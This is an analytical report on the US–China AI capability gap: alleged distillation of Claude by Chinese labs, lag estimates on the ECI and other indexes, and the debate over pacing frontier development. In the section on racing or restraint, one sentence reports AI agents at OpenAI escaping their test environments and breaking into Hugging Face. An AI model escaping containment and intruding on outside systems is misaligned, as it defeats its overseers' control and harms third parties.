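DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, had partly addressed the question in its R1 paper. But it acknowledged only OpenAI answers that came from ordinary web pages, which doesn't address the accusation that it deliberately collected OpenAI's output.

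### From exchanges to training data

DeepSeek, whose models had drawn the most attention in Washington, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count. Lambert judged in Interconnects that so little data would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4, and guessed that a small team had collected it without most of the company knowing.

In September, Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, about 80 times its February figure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Those exchanges came after V4 Pro's release, so they can't explain how good that model was.

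| Company | Count published by June 2026 | Count published in September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
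| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

The counts overlap, so adding the columns would count some exchanges twice. Alibaba's earlier figure covers April 22 to June 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP. The report cautions that all such figures are a company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses. The rise since February may partly reflect better detection.

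To compare the counts with a training dataset, Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the February exchanges from Moonshot and MiniMax at about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The set of worked examples for Olmo 3, which he helped build, contained 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. By this estimate, the two Chinese labs had enough data to meaningfully improve their models' post-training.

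On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. That is a small amount of training data for a flagship model, but close to the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek had used to train its own student models on R1's answers. Since about 1,000 good examples can greatly improve a model's mathematics, even the February volume could have mattered for a single skill.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the Olmo 3 set. The federal advisory mentions only "billions of tokens", which would imply far shorter exchanges. Anthropic's own account, that it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers, is closer to the higher estimate (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, "Anthropic reports progress against distillation").

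Much of this text may never have become training examples. The federal agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, which could speed up the company's research without directly teaching its model anything. In some of the February exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, which can help a lab while adding almost no text to its training data. Lambert also points out that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student worse, so labs have to experiment to find out which outputs help. The volumes are high enough that distillation could have had a large effect, but they don't measure that effect.

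### Computing power and months

Epoch AI asked how Chinese labs keep up with so little computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, which would offset part of such a difference.

A rough conversion shows what this could mean in months. Suppose the frontier's effective computing power (its computing power multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) grows by a factor of g each year. Cutting the computing power needed for a given model by a factor of s is then worth

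12 × ln s / ln g months.

The table uses two illustrative growth rates. The fourfold rate is Amodei's estimate of how fast the cost of a given quality falls, and excludes growth in spending. The tenfold rate is an assumption that also accounts for larger training runs.

| Saving in computing power | Worth in months if g = 4 | Worth in months if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6 | 4 |
| Threefold | 10 | 6 |
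| Fivefold | 14 | 8 |
| Tenfold | 20 | 12 |

On these assumptions, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power and no other advantage would be 12 to 20 months behind. Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months. If the leading Chinese labs have a tenth of the leader's computing power, something else shortened their lag by 5 to 13 months, which is equivalent to cutting the computing power they needed by a factor of about 2.6 to 4.5.

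Distillation could account for all of that saving, but so could other things, such as learning from published research and hiring people who worked at leading labs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power.

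Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas alone could offset a tenfold difference. Leading labs can copy too, and even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to work out a lot for themselves.

### Dividing up the credit for one model

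After Kimi K3's release, the researcher Gavin Leech published a rough breakdown of where its capabilities came from. mtslive cited it in *America First* to support the idea that Chinese progress depends on American progress. But mtslive did not know how confident Leech would be in the numbers, called the whole argument speculation, and wanted someone to measure what proportion of a foreign model's ability comes from American models.

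The share of China's catch-up that distillation explains may have no single right value, because different kinds of training can substitute for each other. For example, in DeepSeek's experiments with R1, training on worked examples before reinforcement learning accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain on AIME 2024. But R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples, ended with a higher score, so by that comparison the examples contributed nothing to the final score on this test.

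The same ambiguity applies to examples from an American model. A lab may rely on them heavily and still be able to replace them at moderate cost, as Millidge expects. A forecast depends more on how much worse or later a Chinese model would have been without Claude's examples than on what share of its training data they made up.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman argue that distillation makes Chinese capabilities look more independently developed than they are. They want sanctions on the companies involved but concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed".

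### When Chinese scores sped up

scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation began by looking for a date when Chinese progress became unusually fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, although the American labs had more computing power, data and talent.

scaling01 did not consider this a particularly good estimate and offered several other explanations. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, because the leader shows which directions work. The index also tests popular skills that respond well to reinforcement learning. Moreover, the comparison covered only the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, whose risky bets had paid off, and the period may have been a lucky one.

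The acceleration also depends on which index one uses. On the ECI, Z.ai was improving by 16.2 points a year and Moonshot by 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18.1 without Mythos Preview). If distillation had caused a broad acceleration in late 2025, that acceleration should have appeared on the ECI too.

The accusations also don't point to a clear starting date. The federal agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier. But nearly all the exchanges Anthropic counted came after the ECI gap's low point in January 2025, and SCSP's chart shows the gap growing to about 9 points by that November. American progress could have outweighed a growing benefit from distillation during those months, so the wider gap doesn't show that distillation was unimportant.

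Better dates wouldn't show how much distillation contributes, because the rival explanations predict the same sequence of events. An American lab releases a model with a new skill, and Chinese models acquire it months later. A lab that distills has to wait for the American model to be released. But a lab that does its own research may also wait until an American release shows that an approach works, and a lab short of chips will take longer to train a model even if it started at the same time. If the delay gets shorter, the cause could be more distillation, better research or more chips.

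scaling01 therefore proposed comparing skills instead of dates. American companies block many requests related to hacking and to biological or chemical weapons. A lab that depends on distillation should thus be weakest in those areas, especially as Chinese companies do less safety training that might hold their own models back. GLM-5.2's early stall on AISI's simulated network seemed to fit this prediction. CAISI's estimates did not, since they put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

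The proposed test also works only if the American safeguards work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that Z.ai distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If so, a Chinese model that is good at hacking could have gained much of that skill from American models.

### The crackdown in late 2026

Cutting off Chinese labs' access to American models' outputs would be a more direct test. If the labs depend on those outputs, their next models should arrive later or improve less, with the largest effect on the labs that had distilled most. Progress should also slow more in skills such as coding and tool use, which Anthropic named as the main targets, than in mathematics, for which Lambert sees plenty of alternative teacher models. Evaluators would need to track these differences on held-out tests, and the labs' chip supply would have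 to stay roughly the same.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that, because of new safeguards, distillers were collecting around 90 to 99% less of Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic considers the data they want most.

Anthropic also measured how much a student model gains from that reasoning. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%, as 许 reported. The difference is about 0.5 log-odds, compared with GPT-5.5's lead of 0.4 over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same benchmark in CAISI's tests in May. Hiding the reasoning can therefore lower a student's score by about as much as the whole US–China gap on that test. However, SWE-bench Verified is a public test on which that gap was already small, and the result comes from Anthropic, which sells the teacher model.

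The first reports of delays came in November. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not by November 26, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) described DeepSeek's flagship as stalled too.

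These reports are the most direct evidence so far that distillation affects how fast Chinese labs can release models, but the evidence is thin. The explanation for GLM-5.5's delay comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, up from 750 billion in Z.ai's existing model, and that increase alone could cause delays.

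A second American measure then made it harder to isolate the effect of the first. On November 19, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centers. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In a forecast that addresses chips but not distillation, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely.

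The order of events helps a little in separating the effects of the safeguards and the rule. Z.ai's source blamed the safeguards for a delay that had apparently begun before the rule took effect, and blamed the rule for the further delay into 2027. But any slowdown in Chinese models during 2027 will have at least two possible causes. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list other American contributions to Chinese models, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments and the help that American models give researchers. Blocking accounts can remove some of that help along with the training data, so even a clear slowdown after a cutoff would overstate the effect of distillation alone.

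If Chinese models kept improving at the old pace, that would not prove that distillation had been unimportant, either. Labs can keep using the data they collected before October, and they can turn to other American models. Anthropic warned that its defenses might achieve little if distillers switched to less protected models. A 90 to 99% drop in the reasoning collected from Claude may therefore reduce the total supply of distillation data by much less.

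The safeguards have not yet had a visible effect on the measured lag. The warning in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind was a forecast, and a nine-month lag would still be within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has found since 2023. Models released that autumn are also weak evidence, because their developers could have collected much of the data before the safeguards took effect.

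Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. It builds on the existing 750-billion-parameter model, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai's own engineering can make up for at least some of what it has lost, though data collected earlier could also have contributed.

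## Lags in months, release dates and unreleased models

To estimate how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones, an analyst picks a Chinese model, finds the American model that was about as good, and counts the time between them. Choices at each step can change the answer by several months. Most analysts count from public release, although companies may finish and use a model well before then.

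### Turning a score into a lag

The top American score rises only when a company releases a better model, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Epoch AI gave it 157.3 on the ECI in September. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), released on March 5.

| Method of counting | Kimi K3's lag in months |
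|---|---|
| From the last leading American model it beat | 5.3 |
| From the first American model that beat it | 4.4 |
| From a date between those two, in proportion to the scores | 4.9 |
| From the date when Epoch AI's American trend line reached 157.3 | 5.1 |
| Between a Chinese and an American trend line | 6.1 |

The last figure is from scaling01, who prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing. However, trend lines smooth over sudden changes. Kimi K3 was better than the Chinese trend predicted, so comparing the two lines understates its performance.

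Uncertainty about the score affects the measured lag more than the choice of method does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Counted from the first American model to score higher, the lag is 7.1 months at the low end of that interval and 2.8 months at the high end.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day it was announced and 5.3 months behind by August 13, the date of the last models on Epoch AI's list. Articles written on release day therefore report the lag at its lowest.

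The measured lag can also depend on which Chinese model is used. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model to date and put it eight months behind. On the ECI, V4 Pro has a similar lag of 8.5 months, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores higher and was only about five months behind.

### Epoch AI's averages

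Epoch AI has published three average lags, which people often quote side by side.

| Models that trail | Period | Average lag | When a follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | Within one ECI point |
| Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, headlined as 3 | Difference not statistically significant |
| Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Difference not statistically significant |

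The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. Epoch AI gave the earlier average a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure. It also averaged over score levels in the earlier analysis but over days in the later one, which gives more weight to a long wait at a single level.

Part of the difference between three months and seven comes from Meta, whose open-weight models are American. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was about one ECI point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI rated the two on par. The best Chinese model at the time, Qwen2-72B, was almost five points behind.

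In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models didn't yet have enough test results to be scored.

### Why 8 points became four months

The four-month lag Epoch AI reported for early 2026 corresponded to an average gap of 8 ECI points, which the frontier normally takes almost seven months to gain.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for ties. Epoch AI re-estimated all the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that was probably worse could therefore count as having caught up.

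When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The two extra months are worth about 2.3 points at the frontier's usual pace, so the tie rule allows a deficit of roughly that size. The remaining month is within the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the gap was 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months of progress.

The tie rule also shortens the measured lag when scores are noisy, because it is harder to show that an older closed model is better than an open model that has had little testing. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the typical lag in early 2026, while four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

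### How long Chinese models took to reach American levels

A forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower catches up, after which it can be measured. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. In the last column, a Chinese model is considered to have caught up once it comes within one point.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model with a higher score | Months taken | Months taken to come within one point |
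|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 | 14.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Chinese developers caught up with o1-preview unusually fast, took longer to match the models of 2025, and then sped up again. The recent improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the table can't include levels that no Chinese model had reached by August. One of these is the level of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was more than five months old by then.

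The gap in points followed a similar course. In earlier versions of the ECI, the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In the September 2026 scores, it was 24 for early September 2023, 3 for January 2025 and 7 for November 2025. Past gaps can change because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. For example, between the scores from around the end of 2025 and those from September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 145.1 to 146.1.

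American scores have risen quickly since. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both had 166 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That is about 6 points above Epoch AI's September trend line, or five months ahead of it.

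Kimi K3 had the highest Chinese score on the September list, 157.3. That is almost 17 points below 174, but this compares a July model with a November one. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would have to score about 169, or 11 to 12 points more than Kimi K3, for the gap to be no larger than in August. The top American score normally takes about ten months to rise that much, so the gap has probably widened.

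### Kimi K3 on two indexes

scaling01 put Kimi K3 only about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but about five months behind on the ECI. Yet Kimi K3 scores close to Claude Opus 4.8 on both indexes. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it 57 points and calls it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the ECI, it is less than half a point below Opus 4.8, which has 157.7 points.

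The two indexes differ in which American models were ahead of Opus 4.8. By scaling01's dates, Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index is between 1.2 months, the age of Fable 5 at the time, and 1.6 months, the age of Opus 4.8. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Opus 4.8's level in March. Without OpenAI's "Pro" models, GPT-5.5 would be the first American model to beat Kimi K3 on the ECI, and the lag would fall from 4.4 months to 2.8.

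The short lag therefore doesn't mean Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models. Moonshot AI acknowledged in *Kimi K3* that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. scaling01 compared trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index and found a lag of 2.9 months, almost twice the figure for Kimi K3 alone.

scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level, which he estimated at 161 points.

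| Trend extended | Expected date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | November 7 to February 22 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | October 24 to April 21 |
| Best Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | December 28 to June 18 |

The ranges for the two companies run from about 7 to 12 months after Mythos Preview was announced on April 7. None of the expected dates had passed by December 5, so it is too early to judge the forecasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have reached the target, but this can't be determined without an ECI score.

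New scores have hardly changed the forecast for when Moonshot will match Mythos Preview. Since July, Fable 5's score has risen from 160 to 162.5, and Kimi K3's from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3. If Mythos Preview's score would have risen along with Fable 5's, Moonshot would match it around December 27 at its earlier pace of 13.8 points a year. In hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks after five months, sooner than these forecasts for overall scores.

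The record has meanwhile risen to 174 points, set by Fable 5.2. At the same pace, Moonshot would reach that score around the end of September 2027, nearly 11 months after Fable 5.2 did.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, after Chinese companies had attracted little attention for more than two months. 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that commentators had begun to ask whether Chinese models were finished. 佘 also wrote that Kimi K3 had cut the lag from over a year to about four months. The ECI supports the four-month figure, but Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model just before Kimi K3, was only about seven months behind.

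Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model of that name 55 points. Franzen's (2026) *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* noted that it ranked above GPT-6 Astra. The model was set to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. On the revised index, its score fell to 46 or 47, and reports put it between 11 and 18 points behind the leaders.

On another measure, the Progress Index, the lag is 93 days, or about three months, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the same index, Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, took 177 days to reach Fable 5's level. The index only launched in late October, so it has little track record. The 93-day figure may be accurate for the tests the index covers, but it provides little evidence about whether the lag on the ECI has shrunk since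 Kimi K3.

### When release dates mislead

Suppose an American company keeps a finished model to itself for d_US months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits d_CN months. The lag between release dates is then

measured lag = real lag + d_CN − d_US,

where the real lag is the time between the dates on which they finished equally capable models. If the American company waits three months and the Chinese one waits one month, a real lag of seven months looks like five.

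If American and Chinese companies wait equally long before releasing their models, the delays don't affect the measured lag in months. Release dates understate the American lead if American companies wait longer, and overstate it if Chinese companies do. They create a false trend only if the difference between the waits changes over time. At the frontier's usual pace of progress, each month that an American company holds back a model shrinks the measured gap by about 1.2 ECI points.

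### o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

Amodei, whose company built one of the models in question, gave training dates in January 2025 that suggest American companies waited longer to release their models. The dates imply that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to five months before its release in June 2024, while DeepSeek released V3 within two months of training it. The two releases were about six months apart, but Amodei estimated a gap of seven to ten months based on the training dates. For this pair, release dates understated the American lead by perhaps one to four months.

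R1's lag is harder to correct. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview and about one month after the finished o1, and its ECI score falls between theirs. Epoch AI's minimum lag of four months seems to be the interval from o1-preview to R1. It is unclear how long OpenAI had been using a model of o1-preview's quality internally. DeepSeek can't have waited long to release R1, because it had finished training the underlying V3 model only weeks earlier.

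The timing of o3 matters more for the gap measured in January 2025. OpenAI presented o3 on December 20 but didn't release it until April 16, almost four months later, and R1 came out in between. The ECI gap at the end of January was 3 points because it was measured between R1 and o1. If o3 had counted from the day OpenAI presented it, the gap would have been about 7 points. That figure uses the score of the version released in April, which may have differed from the one presented in December.

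The gap was slightly smaller at the end of July 2025, when o3 was already public. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, less than two weeks after the Chinese model that had narrowed the gap. Counting GPT-5 from late July would widen the gap from 2.7 points to 5.2. Both low points came while OpenAI had a much better model close to release. Chinese models had improved, but comparing only public models made the remaining gap look about half as large as it was.

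### Models held back in 2026

The choice of date can change the measured lag by months, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's employees had access to a version by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the same version. Fable 5, which had a similar estimated ECI score, came out on June 9. If Moonshot reaches that level on December 23, as scaling01 expects, its lag will be 9.9 months from internal use, 8.5 from the announcement, or 6.5 from Fable 5's release.

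scaling01 attributed July's talk of a Chinese catch-up to American labs holding back models, presuming that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1. That model's later ECI score allows a rough check. If Fable 5.1 had been public in July, the American lead over Kimi K3 would have been almost 9 points instead of 5. This supports the argument if the July version was as good as the one Anthropic later released.

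Government action has also affected release dates. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6's release at the government's request. A withdrawal changes which models customers can use on a given day, but not a lag counted from first release. A delayed release makes the American lead look smaller whether the comparison uses first release dates or the models available on a given day.

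In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't convert this difference into months without scores or completion dates. They also can't tell how much the public gap understates the American lead, because Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. If American companies started keeping their best models for internal use, Chinese models could overtake the public American ones while the real lead grew. That had not happened by November, when the release of Fable 5.2 sharply raised the public frontier.

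### What is known about Chinese delays

Much less is known about how long Chinese companies hold back finished models. But before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Tests of the released weights could therefore understate the hacking ability Moonshot had reached internally.

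The weights came out on November 4, 12 days after customers could first use the model. Using that date instead of the announcement date would lengthen the lag by almost half a month. EconoTimes has reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releasing models, based on how they compare with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. If DeepSeek uses such a policy to hold back its strongest models, public comparisons will increasingly overstate the American lead over DeepSeek.

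A model can be released late because its development was slow, rather than because the company held it back once it was finished. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November, and the reported causes, safeguards against distillation and limited computing power, would have slowed its development. Delays of this kind are part of the real lag. Distinguishing them from waits before release would require companies to disclose when their employees first used each model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

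## What the size of the gap implies for racing or restraint

In autumn 2026, Americans argued over whether their country could safely slow AI development. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for "pacing" the frontier. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

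The usual objection concerns China and has three premises:

1. The American lead is small.
2. If American labs slowed down, China would take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

Gap figures measure only the size of the lead. The case against slowing needs only the second and third premises, though a small lead makes the second more plausible. Whether China would take the lead also depends on how much American labs slow down, for how long, and how fast Chinese labs would improve in the meantime.

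Suppose both countries have been improving at the same pace, and American labs then slow to a fraction f of that pace while China does not slow. An American lead of L months then lasts L/(1 − f) months. The table uses the shortest, average and longest lags that Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025.

| US lead at the start | Lasts at 90% of earlier speed | Lasts at half speed | Lasts at a standstill |
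|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 70 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 14 months | 140 months | 28 months | 14 months |

Mistaking a four-month lead for a seven-month one could make a six-month halt look safe when it isn't. The mistake hardly matters for a 10% slowdown, because the lead would last more than three years either way.

Most safety rules under discussion in 2025 would have slowed American labs by much less than 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that disclosure and testing rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. It also equated America's tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of progress. At that rate, a 2% increase in cost would set a lab back three to six days. The conclusion would hold even if the added cost were several times higher, but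 the estimate doesn't cover pacing, which is meant to slow development.

A steadier pace might delay development less than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, some of which a steadier pace might have saved.

Measuring the gap can't settle the third premise. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends the premise by arguing that AI could automate repression and shift the military balance, and that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. It reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an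 AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

People can also accept the third premise and still want to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but proposes legal limits on the speed of development.

### Room to slow down, or a lead to protect

A larger gap can support either racing or restraint. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued that the American lead was large enough that a slowdown of about a month would not risk losing it, so only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate in the first phase. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months and urged Americans to pull further ahead.

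Abu Baker had claimed that the lead was larger than the forecast scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. A commenter pointed out that the scenario put China about six months behind in mid-2026. The commenter gave Kimi K3.1 Pro an ECI score of 162. GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score exactly six months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. If that score is right, the forecast was close, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points below the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November. Abu Baker withdrew the comparison but kept the conclusion, which is reasonable because a six-month lead also leaves room for a one-month slowdown.

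Whether a lead is long enough depends on what people want to use it for. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A six-month lead would be longer than either delay but shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

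Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than any measured lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland thinks American labs should resume research, but go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

A small gap thus gives Lifland a reason to negotiate, though people usually cite it as a reason to race. Anthropic instead wants to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without adequate testing, and it expects talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. A lead of that length would provide about the extra time Amodei wants, if the companies spent it on safety instead of trying to extend the lead.

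RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but warned policymakers against overreacting because the United States had far more computing power. Chinese models did not match American ones on the ECI in 2025, but the argument about computing power doesn't depend on that forecast.

Theft could make the size of the lead irrelevant. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models or the secrets behind them overnight. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) notes that a security startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that racing before the labs are secure could give Beijing the most dangerous model. On this view, slowing down to improve security would protect the lead.

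### The gap if American labs slowed down

Today's lag was measured with American labs moving at full speed. On December 1, 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that people deciding whether to slow down should instead ask how large the gap would be if the United States did so. They were considering a case in which China refuses a deal and American companies slow down anyway. The danger is that China catches up during the slowdown, and the current lag can't show whether it would.

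They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The latter comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from America, and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence may be large and American companies can do something about it.

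A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether China's progress is homegrown or copied from American models. Suppose the best American model scores 107 on some index and the best Chinese model scores 100. Both countries' top scores have been rising by one point a month, so China is seven months behind. American progress then slows to half a point a month. If China's progress is homegrown, it continues at one point a month. If it depends on copying, China always reaches the level American models had seven months earlier.

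| Months after the slowdown begins | US | China, homegrown | US lead | China, copying | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 100 | 7 | 100 | 7 |
| 7 | 110.5 | 107 | 3.5 | 107 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 114 | 114 | 0 | 110.5 | 3.5 |
| 21 | 117.5 | 121 | −3.5 | 114 | 3.5 |

If the United States slows down and Chinese progress is homegrown, China catches up after 14 months and then takes the lead. If Chinese progress comes from copying US models, China slows down too and never passes the United States.

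For the first seven months, however, nobody could use the scores to tell the two cases apart. In both, China would still be matching advances that American labs made before slowing, and the American lead in points would halve. In the copying case, the smaller gap would look like Chinese catch-up even though the lag in months had not changed.

China's real progress comes partly from its own research and partly from copying American models. Once China drew level, it would have no better American model to copy, so it could overtake only if its own research moved faster than the slowed American labs. If China's own pace is low, American labs could slow down a great deal without losing the lead, but nobody has measured that pace.

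An American slowdown would not reduce every input that China gets from the US. Smuggled chips would work just as well, so they count as China's own resources when estimating the slowdown's effect. Distillation would help less, because a student model needs a better teacher to keep learning from it. Blocking distillation would slow China directly, but it would also make the remaining Chinese progress less dependent on the American pace.

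mtslive noticed a tension in the usual warnings about China. Some of the people who fear that China would overtake a slower United States also say that Chinese labs advance by copying American models. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, for example, describes the American lead as slight and says that copying and theft kept China from falling irrecoverably behind. If so, China would have trouble taking the lead once there was less to copy. mtslive speculated that pacing by American companies alone might then slow the whole world without a treaty.

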